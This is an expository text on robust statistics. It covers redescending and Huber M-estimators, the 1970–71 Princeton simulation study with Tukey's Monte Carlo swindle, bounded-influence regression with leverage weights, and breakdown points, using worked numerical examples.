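Stronger results need assumptions about the data. In simulations in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016), gradient descent on the biweight loss reached the same point from every start, even when a large share of the data was contaminated. Earlier general theory required the number of observations n to exceed a multiple of d log d, where d is the number of coefficients. Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, reduced this requirement to a constant multiple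 of d for normally distributed inputs. When n exceeds that multiple and both n and d are large, all local minima in the region they consider have nearly the same estimation error and loss. They expect only one minimum in this case but have not proved it.

They also ran gradient descent with 200 coefficients from 30 random starts on each of 30 data sets. The runs ended at the same point when there were enough observations per coefficient and far apart when there were too few. The exact threshold is a conjecture. Their theory assumes noise that is independent of the inputs, so it does not cover errors concentrated at unusual inputs.

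### When a capped ψ is the better choice

A redescending ψ helps most when the errors are far from the centre and all on one side. In the earlier example, with 10% of the data four standard deviations above the centre, the biweight's bias is 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 for the Huber estimate. If the bad values are only a little over two standard deviations out, the biweight's bias rises to about 0.20, slightly more than the Huber estimate's.

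In *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, Klooster and Nielsen (2025) proved that the biweight recovers the true centre in large samples if the outliers move ever farther away as the sample grows, while the median and the Huber estimator remain biased if the contamination is one-sided. They then simulated normal samples of 100 in which 20% of the values lay a fixed distance above the largest good value. The table gives the bias in standard deviations.

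| Estimator | Scale | 1 s.d. above | 3 s.d. above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | not needed | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Huber | known | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Huber | MAD | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Biweight | known | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Biweight | MAD | 0.52 | 0.20 |

With the nearer outliers and the scale estimated by the MAD, the biweight is no better than the Huber estimator. Its bias is 0.39 even in samples of 6,400, because contamination inflates the MAD. By Klooster and Nielsen's formula, the MAD is 38% too large when 20% of the observations are outliers on one side. This moves the biweight's rejection point from 4.7 to 6.5 true standard deviations. The nearer outliers lie about 3.4 standard deviations from the centre, so they keep roughly half their weight.

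A scale estimate that is too small is more dangerous than one that is too large. In another simulation with 100 observations, 40% of them outliers, the biweight converged on the outliers once the assumed scale fell below about 0.65 times the true scale. The Huber estimator only moves towards the median when the assumed scale is too small.

A monotone ψ such as Huber's is safer than a redescending one if the scale is uncertain or the suspect values lie close to the good ones. It is also the natural choice for the first estimate, when no reliable starting value is available, because its convex loss has no false minima. *General M-estimators of location on Riemannian manifolds* (2025) similarly relies on convexity to prove uniqueness for data on curved spaces. A practical compromise is to compute a monotone estimate first and use it as the starting value for a redescending one.

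A monotone ψ also suits data in which a distant value, such as the 4.6 hours, may be genuine, because it limits that value's influence without removing it.

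## Testing estimators by simulation: the Princeton study of 1970–71

The variance formulas used so far are exact only in the limit of large samples, so an estimator may behave differently with twenty observations. In 1970–71 a group at Princeton University used a computer to test how estimators perform in small samples. They drew artificial samples from known distributions, applied dozens of estimators to each sample and compared how far the estimates scattered around the true centre.

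### A project small enough to finish by June

Peter Bickel, Hampel and Huber joined Tukey at Princeton for the 1970–71 academic year, as the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2018) of Hampel recounts. Tukey tried out new ideas on his three visitors. According to Huber, when they rejected an idea, Tukey would either withdraw it or return with a sophisticated mathematical argument, and they never knew whether he had just invented that argument.

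David Andrews proposed a joint study just before Christmas 1970, and the group had only until early June 1971 to finish it. Huber was then working on the theory of robust regression, and he thought all of them cared more about regression and the analysis of variance than about the centre of a single batch of numbers. They still chose the single batch, because it was the only area they believed they understood that had open questions about small samples, and because a broader study would have had little chance of being ready in time.

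Tukey's 1960 paper dealt with large samples and barely visible departures from the normal distribution. By the time of the Princeton study, he wanted compromise estimators that would work well in small samples over the whole range from normal to very heavy-tailed errors.

The results appeared in 1972 as *Robust Estimates of Location*, by Andrews, Bickel, Hampel, Huber, W. H. Rogers and Tukey.

### Estimators and situations

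Huber put the number of estimators at 68, while Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, counted 64. The estimators included trimmed means, M-estimators and several that members of the group designed for the study, among them Hampel's three-part redescending functions.

The group used about twenty error distributions. Most samples had 20 observations, and some had 5, 10 or 40. Huber's figure of some 40 "situations" counts each combination of distribution and sample size separately. Running every distribution at all four sizes would have given about 80, so the group must have used sizes other than 20 for only some distributions.

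All the distributions were symmetric, and the non-normal ones had longer tails than the normal. They included Student's t-distributions, contaminated normals such as Tukey's mixture, and the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Another was the "slash", the distribution of a normal variable divided by an independent uniform one, which Tukey described as no more realistic than the normal but unrealistic in the opposite direction.

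In the "one-wild" situation, every sample of 20 has 19 observations from a standard normal distribution and one from a normal distribution with ten times the spread. If contamination is instead random at a rate of 5%, 36% of samples of this size contain no bad value. Kafadar reports that the study led to the idea of judging an estimator at three "corners" (the normal distribution, the slash and the one-wild situation), on the assumption that real data fall between them.

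### The Monte Carlo swindle

A plain simulation would have been too noisy. Suppose that for normal data, the variance multiplied by the sample size is 1.05 for some estimator and 1.00 for the mean. A variance calculated from 1,000 simulated estimates has a standard error of about 4.5%, or 0.047 for this estimator, which is nearly as large as the 0.05 difference between the two. Huber recalled that the group became "painfully aware" of this problem.

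Tukey's solution, which he called a Monte Carlo swindle, uses information that the simulator has and the estimator doesn't. Each error has the form X = Y/Z, where Y is standard normal and Z is an independent positive variable. The program draws both, but the estimator receives only X. Once the Z values are known, each Xᵢ is normal with variance 1/Zᵢ², and the best estimate of the centre is the weighted mean

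W = Σ Zᵢ²Xᵢ / Σ Zᵢ²,

which has variance 1/ΣZᵢ².

Now write the estimate as T = W + (T − W). Adding a constant to every observation changes T and W by the same amount, so T − W depends only on the differences between observations. For normal variables with known variances, W is independent of those differences. The variances of the two parts therefore add up:

Var(T) = E[1/ΣZᵢ²] + E[(T − W)²].

The first term is the same for every estimator, and we can often calculate it exactly. For normal data it is 1/n, and for the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom it is 3/(3n − 2). The simulation only has to estimate the second term. In the example above, n times this term is 0.05, so a 4.5% error is only about 0.002. Without the swindle, the same precision would take more than 400 times as many samples.

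The swindle helps less when the tails are heavy. For 20 Cauchy observations the exact part is 1.11 after multiplying by n, which is less than half the variance of even the best estimators, so most of the variance still has to come from the simulation. The swindle also could not be used for skewed errors, because a normal variable divided by an independent positive one is always symmetric.

### How the estimators compared

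Hampel wrote in his 1973 survey that the mean was in the study only "for reference purposes to show how bad it is". In the one-wild situation with 20 observations, 19 have variance 1 and one has variance 100, so the variance of the mean times n is (19 × 1 + 100)/20 = 5.95. Someone who knew which observation was wild could reduce this to 1.05.

The table gives large-sample variances, calculated with the formulas from earlier sections, for four kinds of error that the study covered. The 5% column is the large-sample counterpart of the one-wild situation. The last two estimators use the MAD to measure scale. The values for 20 observations differ somewhat, especially for the Cauchy distribution.

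| Estimator | Normal | 5% with ten times the spread | t, 3 degrees of freedom | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 5.95 | 3.00 | infinite |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.72 | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.61 | 4.77 |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 1.04 | 1.23 | 1.62 | 3.77 |
| 25A | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.63 | 3.24 |

The trimmed mean and the Huber estimator perform almost equally well in the first three columns. Both lose a few per cent in efficiency on normal data and avoid most of the damage from a few wild values. The estimator 25A does better than both when the wild values are far out, because it ignores them. In the second column, the Huber estimator's variance is about 10 per cent higher than 25A's.

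This agrees with Hampel's *Robust statistics: a brief introduction and overview* (2001), which puts the avoidable loss of Huber estimators at about 10–20% in typical cases with outliers. He judged smoothly redescending estimators to be between "about as good" as Huber estimators and "clearly better", and only marginally worse where the Huber estimator is optimal. The advantage disappears when large errors shade gradually into ordinary ones, as in the t-distribution, where the three estimators differ by only about 1%.

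Hampel (1997) argued in *Is statistics too difficult?* that the study succeeded because its members could use asymptotic theory to interpret the many isolated numbers that computer runs produce. The theory also let them extrapolate to situations they had not simulated.

### The 1972 run and hard rejection

The 1970–71 study was the first in a series of simulations, which Tukey labelled with letters of the alphabet. He reserved the "H-wave" for Bickel, Hampel and Huber, who ran it in 1972, when Tukey and his co-workers had already reached about N. Huber had heard that Tukey eventually used up the alphabet and still had the energy to continue.

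The three used the H-wave to fill what Huber called two conspicuous omissions, estimators based on ranks and the common practice of rejecting outliers and then averaging the rest. (Kafadar lists rank-based estimators among the original set, so the first omission may have been only partial.)

Many rejection rules fail because an outlier inflates the standard deviation used to judge it. In a sample of n observations, no value can lie more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean. For ten observations this limit is 2.85, so a rule that rejects values more than three standard deviations from the mean can never reject anything. When 4.6 hours is miswritten as 46 in the sleep data, the impossible value lies 2.84 standard deviations from the mean and is not rejected.

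Grubbs's rule, which Hampel called the most common, uses a cut-off that depends on the sample size. For ten observations and a 5% significance level, the cut-off is 2.29, so the rule does reject the 46. But if two of the ten values are equally far out on the same side, neither can be more than 1.90 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps both, however far out they are. Hampel wrote that Grubbs's rule can barely detect one distant outlier in ten, and that some other rules can't reject even one in twenty.

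Measuring distance from the median in MADs solves this problem. The value 46 is then about 75 rescaled MADs from the median, and a second such value would hardly change the result. Even so, Hampel found that on high-quality data, the mean after a good rejection rule is typically at least 10–20% less efficient than better robust methods.

Rejection by eye does about equally well. In a small simulation in 1977, Relles and Rogers let five statisticians discard whatever values they considered suspicious. The statisticians' avoidable losses were again about 10–20%, which Hampel considered acceptable for fairly high standards but not for the highest.

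### Were the tails too heavy?

The group disagreed about which distributions to include. Huber wanted the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, to fill the gap between the nearly normal distributions and the very heavy-tailed ones. Tukey thought it was too close to the normal distribution and would waste a slot, and Huber had to do a lot of persuading to get it included. At a meeting a few months later, a senior statistician told Huber that the same distribution was too long-tailed to matter in practice. Huber thought the truth was somewhere between these two views.

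The table above gives some support to each side. Tukey was right that this distribution hardly helps in choosing among the good robust estimators, because their variances there are nearly equal. But it is a demanding test for the mean, whose variance is twice the best attainable value of 1.50.

The t-distribution with three degrees of freedom is also close to the distribution of errors in careful measurements. Jeffreys had found 5 to 9 degrees of freedom for errors made under uniform conditions, and Hampel added Jeffreys's qualification that mixed conditions, such as several observers, produce even longer tails. The Cauchy distribution is much more extreme, with about 6% of its values more than ten MADs from the centre, compared with 0.5% for the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. That 6% is within the range of 5–10% wrong values that Hampel had collected from practitioners, but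 many wrong values in real data are much closer to the centre.

Stigler took up this question in 1977 by applying several estimators to old measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, whose true values had since become known. Lightly trimmed means did best, the ordinary mean did respectably, and Stigler concluded that the heavy-tailed simulations had been too pessimistic. Hampel called the comparison fundamentally flawed because it ignored systematic errors. If a faulty instrument shifts every measurement in a series, every estimate from that series is wrong by roughly the same amount, so an estimate's distance from the true value is a poor measure of the estimator. The objection weakens Stigler's ranking of the estimators, but it isn't evidence that real data have Cauchy-like tails.

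The restriction to symmetric errors seems a more serious limitation than the heavy tails, because it kept the study from measuring the bias that one-sided errors cause.

### What happened afterwards

Kafadar credits the book with making simulation an acceptable way to show how well a statistical method performs. In 1972 many statisticians still accepted only analytical theory, and the change took years. She also thinks the biweight, which Tukey proposed shortly after the study, made many of the book's comparisons obsolete.

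By then the remaining differences between good estimators were small. Tukey later wrote that efficiencies between 90% and 100% are nearly the same for users, and that only those who design methods should care about another half per cent. He advised users to run both a classical and a robust method routinely, and to think hard when the results differ enough to matter.

Statisticians have judged the field's later success differently. In 2003 Kafadar considered robust methods routine in much of the statistical literature. At a 2010 conference on robust statistics in Prague, Stigler described how views of the field had changed since the "euphoria" of the 1960s. Hampel had complained in 1997 that large computer packages had once contained ridiculously many robust estimators of location, most of them superfluous, but none of the robust regression methods that users badly needed.

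The Princeton group never produced a comparable study of regression, although Tukey tried repeatedly to organise one. Huber gave several reasons. The goals were hard to define, and suitable test cases were much harder to design. The order of the observations does not affect an estimate of location, but in regression each response belongs to a particular set of inputs, and the effect of a bad response depends on those inputs. It was also impractical for the members to spend another long period in the same place. Their interests had also changed. Tukey turned to exploratory data analysis, and Huber told Buja and Künsch that the Princeton year was the turning point at which he essentially left robustness for data analysis. Decades later, Hampel still regretted that nobody seemed to have followed up all the open problems in Tukey's talk on robust regression.

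## Regression when some points have high leverage

In regression, the effect of a bad response depends on its inputs. The model is y = xᵀθ + u, where x is a vector of inputs, θ holds the unknown coefficients and u is an error. An observation whose inputs lie far from the rest has high leverage, so it can pull the fitted line strongly towards itself. Hampel warned in 1973 that capping the residuals, which is enough for estimating a centre, does not protect a regression from such points.

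### Residual times position

An M-estimator of regression solves

Σ ψ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀT) xᵢ = 0,

and ψ(t) = t gives least squares. To find its influence curve, we move a fraction t of the mass to a point (x₀, y₀) and write Tₜ for the new solution:

(1−t) E[ψ(y − xᵀTₜ) x] + t ψ(y₀ − x₀ᵀTₜ) x₀ = 0.

Differentiating at t = 0 works as it did for location. The movement of Tₜ contributes −E[ψ′(u) xxᵀ] times the influence curve, and the added mass contributes ψ(r₀)x₀, where r₀ is the new point's residual. If the errors are independent of the inputs, the expectation splits into two parts and

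IF(x₀, y₀; T, F) = {ψ(r₀) / E[ψ′(u)]} · {(E[xxᵀ])⁻¹ x₀}.

The first factor, the influence of the residual, is the influence curve of the corresponding location estimator. Hampel called the second factor the influence of position. For a straight line with an intercept, the slope component of the second factor is (x₀ − μ)/s², where μ and s² are the mean and variance of the inputs.

A bounded ψ limits only the factor of the influence that depends on the residual. With Huber's ψ, k = 1.345 and standard normal errors, that factor never exceeds 1.64. But if the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, a point at x₀ = 10 can have an influence of 16.4 on the slope, so 1% of such points can shift the slope by about 0.16. The maximum influence grows in proportion to x₀, so the gross-error sensitivity γ* is infinite for every M-estimator with a bounded ψ that doesn't also limit the effect of the inputs, as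 the *Short course on robust statistics* points out.

The asymptotic covariance matrix also factors, into E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])² times (E[xxᵀ])⁻¹. Only the first factor depends on ψ, and it is the variance that Huber minimised for location, so if the inputs are reliable, Huber's ψ is still the best choice by that criterion.

### Six points

In the data set x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 20 and y = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0, the first five points lie exactly on the line y = x, and the last is wrong. Least squares gives a slope of −0.13 and an intercept of 3.26, with residuals −2.13, −1.00, 0.13, 1.26, 2.39 and −0.66. The wrong point has the second smallest residual in absolute value, and anyone searching for outliers by residual would suspect the correct point (5, 5) first.

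The usual measure of leverage, hᵢ, is the amount by which the fitted value at point i rises when yᵢ rises by 1. Here it is 0.97 for the last point and between 0.17 and 0.26 for the others, so the least-squares line passes close to the last point almost regardless of its y value. The hᵢ add up to the number of coefficients, p, so their average is p/n. Welsch (1980), in *Regression Sensitivity Analysis and Bounded-Influence Estimation*, calls a point a leverage point if its hᵢ is more than twice this average.

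The Huber loss does no better. With k = 1, it is 19.5 on the true line, all of it from the last point, and about 5.0 on the least-squares line. Its minimum is 4.9, at a slope of −0.14. The estimating equation for the slope shows why the true line doesn't minimize the loss. The cap reduces the last residual from −20 to −1, but the equation multiplies it by 20. The other five points can contribute at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 to offset this. The Huber line must therefore pass within 1 of the last point, however wrong that point is.

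A redescending ψ can help because its loss stops growing. With c = 4.685, the biweight loss is 3.7 for the true line and 5.4 for the best line near the least-squares fit. But reweighting that starts from least squares stays at a slope of −0.14, another false local minimum. *The Influence Function of Penalized Regression Estimators* (2015) concludes that only bounded losses such as the biweight are robust to leverage points, while the Huber loss handles outliers in the response. This is true for distant points with very large residuals, but the influence of a distant point with a moderate residual, near the peak of ψ, still grows with its distance. *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models* (2022) finds that the influence functions of a modern class of estimators are also bounded in the response but not in the inputs.

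The simplest remedy is to give the last point less weight because of its position. The median of x is 3.5, and the last point is 16.5 away from it. If we multiply each term of the Huber equation by min(1, 3/distance), the first five points keep weight 1 and the last has weight w = 3/16.5 = 0.18. The slope is then 1 − 1.7w, or about 0.69. Both this weight and the Huber cap on residuals are necessary, because least squares with the same weights gives a slope of only 0.02.

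### Mallows and Schweppe weights

Most proposals for limiting both factors fit one estimating equation, in which rᵢ is the residual:

Σ w(xᵢ) ψ(rᵢ v(xᵢ)) xᵢ = 0.

The influence curve is now w(x₀) ψ(r₀v(x₀)) M⁻¹x₀ for a fixed matrix M. It is bounded if ψ is bounded and w(x) shrinks at least as fast as the length of x grows. The proposals differ in their choice of w and v.

| Estimator | w(x) | v(x) |
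|---|---|---|
| Huber | 1 | 1 |
| Mallows | min(1, b/‖Bx‖) or its square | 1 |
| Hill–Ryan | as Mallows | w(x) |
| Schweppe | decreases with distance | 1/w(x) |
| Hampel–Krasker | 1/‖Ax‖ | ‖Ax‖ |
| Krasker–Welsch | 1/√(xᵀQ⁻¹x) | √(xᵀQ⁻¹x) |

*Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* (Loh, 2015) gives the Mallows and Hill–Ryan forms, where b is a constant and the matrix B sets the scale of the inputs. The matrices A and Q in the last two rows come from the optimality conditions below.

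A Mallows estimator downweights a distant point whether or not the point fits. *Robust Linear Regression* (2014) uses w = √(1 − hᵢ), which is again 0.18 for the last of the six points, and notes that the estimator loses efficiency because it also downweights good leverage points. The Hill–Ryan version loses more efficiency because it multiplies a small residual by w twice.

With Huber's ψ, the product w ψ(r/w) in Schweppe's form is the residual r, capped at ±k·w(x). A distant point has a narrower cap than a central one, but its residual is left unchanged if it falls within that cap.

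The table compares the methods on the six inputs. The second column gives the slope when the last point is (20, 0). The other columns give the efficiency of the slope when the last point is good and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 1, in a study that repeats these six inputs many times. The cap k is 1 throughout.

| Method | Slope with the bad point | Efficiency, errors 0.05 | Efficiency, errors 1 |
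|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.13 | 100% | 100% |
| Huber | −0.14 | 100% | 90% |
| Mallows, w = 0.18 | 0.69 | 71% | 64% |
| Mallows, w = 0.18² | 0.94 | 15% | 13% |
| Schweppe, w = 0.18 | 0.69 | 100% | 61% |
| Without the last point | 1.00 | 4% | 4% |

The bottom row shows that leaving out a good distant point makes the variance of the slope 25 times as large. Squaring the Mallows weight brings the slope close to 1 when the distant point is bad, but discards most of the information when it is good.

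Schweppe's estimator gives the same slope as the first Mallows estimator when the point is bad. If the errors are small, it loses no efficiency when the point is good. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, about 86% of the residuals of good points at x = 20 exceed the cap of 0.18, and the estimator is slightly less efficient than the Mallows version. But the largest influence any one point can have on the slope is 12% lower.

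Mallows estimators also have an advantage when the errors are skewed. *Robust Linear Regression* cites a proof by Carroll and Welsh that Schweppe's estimator is inconsistent in that case. Mallows estimators use the same cap for all points, so capping skewed errors shifts their average by the same amount everywhere, and only the intercept changes. Schweppe's cap depends on x, so the shift does too, and part of it ends up in the slope.

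### The optimal estimators

Hampel's theorem on the smallest variance under a limit on γ* also applies to regression. Suppose there is one coefficient, no intercept, and standard normal errors. The score is then the residual times the input, rx, and the optimal estimator clips it at −b and b. A point therefore gets full weight when |r| is at most b/|x|, and this rule is Schweppe's form with w(x) = 1/|x|. The gradient of the squared loss r²/2 is −rx, so the estimator clips each observation's gradient.

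With several coefficients, rx is a vector, and we shorten it when the resulting influence would be too long:

η = m·r·x, where m = min(1, b/(|r| ‖Ax‖)).

The matrix A must satisfy A⁻¹ = E[m r² xxᵀ]. The influence curve is then A times η, so its length never exceeds b. This is the Hampel–Krasker estimator. Krasker (1980), in *Estimation in Linear Regression Models with Disparate Data Points*, showed that for a single equation it has the smallest sum of asymptotic variances for a given limit on the unstandardised γ*. Peracchi (1991), in *Bounded-influence estimators for the SURE model*, extended the result to systems of several regression equations.

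Peracchi also gives the lowest limit for which a solution exists. For a single equation with p coefficients, it is p/(E|r| E‖x‖). With one coefficient and x always equal to 1, this is 1.253, the median's gross-error sensitivity at the standard normal distribution.

Because the unstandardised γ* depends on the units of the inputs, so does the Hampel–Krasker fit. The Krasker–Welsch estimator avoids this by limiting the self-standardised γ* instead. Its multiplier is

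m = min(1, b/(|r| √(xᵀQ⁻¹x))), where Q = E[m² r² xxᵀ].

A change of units alters x and Q together and leaves m the same. Krasker and Welsch proved in 1982 that this estimator satisfies a necessary but not sufficient first-order condition for strong efficiency under the limit. A strongly efficient estimator has the smallest variance, among estimators that meet the limit, for every combination of coefficients at once.

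The optimal estimators also lose efficiency when distant points are good, but only as much as their limit on influence requires. Their advantage over a well-chosen Mallows estimator can be small. For a line through the origin with the same six inputs and errors of standard deviation 1, a Hampel–Krasker estimator with γ* = 0.37 has an efficiency of 90.5%, compared with 88.5% for the best Mallows estimator with weights min(1, c/|x|) and the same γ*. At γ* = 0.25, close to the minimum of 0.21, the efficiencies are 57% and 50%.

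### Computing the fit, and two data sets

We can compute these estimators by the same reweighting as for location, with a weighted least-squares regression instead of the weighted mean. For Schweppe's form, Wiens (1992) gives each point the weight w ψ(r/w)/r, where r is the residual divided by the scale, and re-estimates the scale in each round as 1.48 times the median of the n − p + 1 largest absolute residuals.

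The Hampel–Krasker and Krasker–Welsch estimators also need A or Q updated during the computation. Wiens warns that the standard errors printed with the last weighted regression are meaningless for these estimators, and gives a further regression that produces standard errors that are correct for large samples.

Wiens tried the method on 21 days of data from a plant that oxidises ammonia to nitric acid. Earlier analysts had concluded that four of the days were transitional and did not belong with the rest. The table gives the coefficient of cooling-water temperature in six fits.

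| Fit | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Least squares, all days | 1.30 |
| Huber, k = 1.5 | 1.06 |
| Huber, k = 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Schweppe, k = 0.87, w = √(1 − h) | 0.72 |
| Schweppe, k = 0.87, w = (1 − h)/√h | 1.06 |
| Least squares without the four days | 0.58 |

Wiens judged the fourth fit the most successful robust fit. Most of its improvement seems to come from the lower cap, since the Huber estimator with k = 0.87 does nearly as well. The other Schweppe fit uses weights above 1 for points of ordinary leverage, which raises their cap to about 1.6. It gives the same coefficient as the Huber fit with k = 1.5.

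Position mattered more in Welsch's example, a study of house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston. Welsch measured each tract's effect by DFFITS, the change in the fitted value at a point when we remove that point, in units of its standard error. It equals

√(hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)) × the studentised residual,

where the second factor is the residual divided by its own standard error, computed without point i. This is the sample version of position times residual.

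One tract in Charlestown, number 381, had a leverage of 0.295, compared with an average of 0.028, and the largest DFFITS, 1.66. Its residual was just too small for Welsch's list of large residuals. The Huber fit reduced its DFFITS only to 1.20. Welsch then multiplied each point by min(1, 0.34/|DFFITS|), a first step towards the Krasker–Welsch weights, and this lowered the tract's DFFITS to 0.13.

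The coefficient of crime was −0.0119 by least squares and −0.011 by the Huber fit. When Welsch removed the five most influential tracts, it became −0.0191, a change of about six standard errors. Removing those tracts barely changed the coefficient of air pollution, which the original study set out to estimate, but the Huber fit moved it by more than a standard error, from −63.8 to −50.4. The bounded-influence fit gave a coefficient similar to the Huber fit's for pollution but a clearly different one for crime.

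Statisticians have disagreed about whether bounded-influence estimators are meant for errors in the inputs. Huber wrote in 1983 that bounded-influence regression is not concerned with such errors. Krasker and Welsch (1983), in *Comment*, replied with surprise that Huber's own minimax approach assumed error-free inputs. Peracchi's simulations show that bounded-influence estimators do help when the inputs contain errors. With 25 observations and a 5% chance of error in each input, a Huber-type estimator was about as biased as maximum likelihood when the errors were large, while the bias of the bounded-influence estimators grew only moderately.

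### Leverage points that hide each other

Leverage is a poor measure of how far a point lies from the rest when there are several distant points. Suppose a second observation at x = 20 joins the six. The two distant points pull the mean of the inputs towards them and inflate the variance, so each has a leverage of only 0.49. Welsch's cut-off is twice the average leverage, or 0.57 for seven points, so neither counts as a leverage point. But the median of the seven inputs is 4 and their rescaled MAD is 2.97, which puts both points 5.4 robust standard deviations from the median.

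With several inputs, we need a centre m and a covariance matrix C that the distant points can't distort. The robust distance of a point is then

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)),

and it can replace the leverage in the weights. If m and C are the ordinary mean and covariance matrix, d² is just (n − 1)(h − 1/n), so leverage is itself a distance of the non-robust kind.

Hampel suggested a procedure for C in 1972. With the inputs centred at m, it looks for a matrix A as follows:

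1. Start with each input's MAD and with correlations computed from signs alone, and choose A so that AAᵀ is the resulting covariance matrix.
2. Transform every point to y = A⁻¹x, which should make the cloud of good points roughly round.
3. Shorten distant points by replacing y with z = ψ(‖y‖) y/‖y‖, which keeps the direction and caps the length.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of the z's. If it is not a fixed multiple of the identity matrix, adjust A and repeat from step 2.

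The final AAᵀ is the estimate of C. Hampel left open whether a solution always exists, whether it is unique and whether the iteration converges. Another method, the minimum covariance determinant, searches for the half of the observations whose ordinary covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It computes m and C from that half, with a correction to the scale, so distant points have no effect on either if they make up less than half of the observations.

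Points can also mask each other's effect on the fit, so Welsch searched for influential groups. The search starts with the m points that have the largest DFFITS, refits without them, and finds the m points whose fitted values change most. Those points form the next group to remove, and the search stops when the group no longer changes. For the Boston data, it identified four tracts and possibly a fifth, and found almost nothing that the single-point measures had missed. A group can still distort the fit when each point's influence is limited, and *Econometric applications of high-breakdown robust regression techniques* (2017) notes that a small percentage of bad observations can greatly change the Krasker–Welsch estimate.

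### A single observation from antiquity

Hampel's example of an extreme leverage point was a single ancient observation in a series of astronomical observations otherwise made much later. If the old observation is physically impossible, we should reject it. If it is the most important point in the data, we have to keep it and tentatively trust it. If it is merely doubtful, we can limit its influence of position as much as we like.

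Schweppe's principle of trusting a distant point if it agrees with the others is little help here. If the errors in the six-point example have a standard deviation of 1, the line fitted to the first five points has a standard error of 5.4 at x = 20. A good observation there could plausibly be 10 units from that line, so a large disagreement does little to show whether the observation or the line is wrong.

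The relation may also be curved over such a long range. The distant observation is then correct but misleading about the slope near the other points. Hampel thought that approximate models of this kind were common, and that limiting the influence of position shifts the fit towards the region where most of the data lie. This is useful for prediction within that region, but it discards much of the only evidence about how the quantity has changed since antiquity. Welsch noted more generally that influential observations may be the only ones that carry certain kinds of information.

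## How much contamination an estimator survives

A limit on the influence of each observation does not limit what many observations can do together. The breakdown point measures this as the fraction of bad data needed to carry an estimate arbitrarily far. Hampel defined it for large samples. In the Huber contamination model, the maximum bias of a functional T is

B(ε) = sup over H of |T((1−ε)F + εH) − T(F)|,

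and the breakdown point ε* is the smallest ε at which B(ε) is infinite. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, credit the simpler finite-sample version to Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983. It involves no probability distribution. Replace any m of the n observations with arbitrary values, and find the smallest m for which the change in the estimate has no bound. The breakdown point is then m/n. (Some authors use the largest m/n that the estimator withstands, which is lower by 1/n.)

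We can illustrate the definition by replacing the m smallest of the ten sleep values with 1,000 hours. We use the Huber estimator with k = 1.5 and recompute the MAD each time.

| Values replaced | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median | Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 101.6 | 1.88 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 201.5 | 126.8 | 1.60 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 301.4 | 251.6 | 2.10 | 2.81 |
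| 4 | 401.3 | 376.4 | 3.50 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 501.2 | 501.3 | 502.3 | 501.2 |

The mean breaks down at 1/10, the trimmed mean at 2/10, and the median and the Huber estimator at 5/10. In large samples these fractions become 0, 10% and 50%. The Huber estimator tolerates this much contamination because each of the m bad values contributes at most k in absolute value to the sum that the estimator sets to zero, and each of the n − m good values can contribute as much in the opposite direction. The good values can therefore offset the bad ones if they are in the majority. Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that every location M-estimator with a symmetric loss and a bounded, monotone ψ has a breakdown point of 1/2. For redescending estimators with a bounded loss, the breakdown point is typically slightly lower.

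Avoiding breakdown is a weak requirement. With four bad values, the Huber estimate is 5.40 hours, which is larger than any genuine value in the sample, but the estimator still has not broken down under the definition.

No estimator of location that follows shifts of the whole sample can survive contamination of half the observations. Suppose we add a large number a to five of ten observations. The contaminated sample differs in five places from both the original sample and the original sample with a added to every value. The estimates for those two samples must be a apart, so the estimate for the contaminated sample must be at least a/2 away from one of them. The restriction to estimators that follow shifts is necessary, because an estimator that always returns zero never breaks down.

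### Where the derivative stops being a guide

The approximation εγ* is only slightly too low at 5% contamination, but it becomes much less accurate at larger fractions. The table compares it with the exact maximum bias at the standard normal distribution. For the median, this bias is Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))). The Huber estimator in the table has k = 1.345 and a known scale.

| ε | Median, εγ* | Median, exact | Huber, εγ* | Huber, exact |
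|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.164 | 0.182 |
| 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.431 | 0.409 | 0.561 |
| 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.967 | 0.655 | 1.247 |

The approximation is linear in ε, whereas the exact bias curves upwards and goes to infinity at ε = 0.5. According to a rule of thumb for location M-estimators in the 1986 textbook by Hampel, Ronchetti, Rousseeuw and Stahel, reproduced in the *Short course on robust statistics*, the approximation tends to be quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and is still usable up to half of it. For the median, these limits are 12.5% and 25% contamination, where the approximation is 13% and 27% too low.

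The influence curve doesn't determine the breakdown point. At the normal distribution, a mean that trims 8.9% of the sample at each end has the same influence curve as the Huber estimator with k = 1.345. But the trimmed mean breaks down at 8.9% contamination and the Huber estimator at 50%.

The *Short course* shows that no estimator that follows shifts has a smaller maximum bias than the median. If the median's maximum bias is b, consider the density that equals (1−ε)φ(x) to the left of b and is symmetric around b. It is nowhere below (1−ε)φ(x), so it is a possible contamination of a normal distribution centred at 0. So is its reflection, which is symmetric around −b. The two densities are the same except for a shift of 2b, so an estimator that follows shifts gives values 2b apart and must be wrong by at least b for one of them. At 10% contamination, a worst-case error of at least 0.14 standard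 deviations is therefore unavoidable, however large the sample.

### Bounded influence with a low breakdown point

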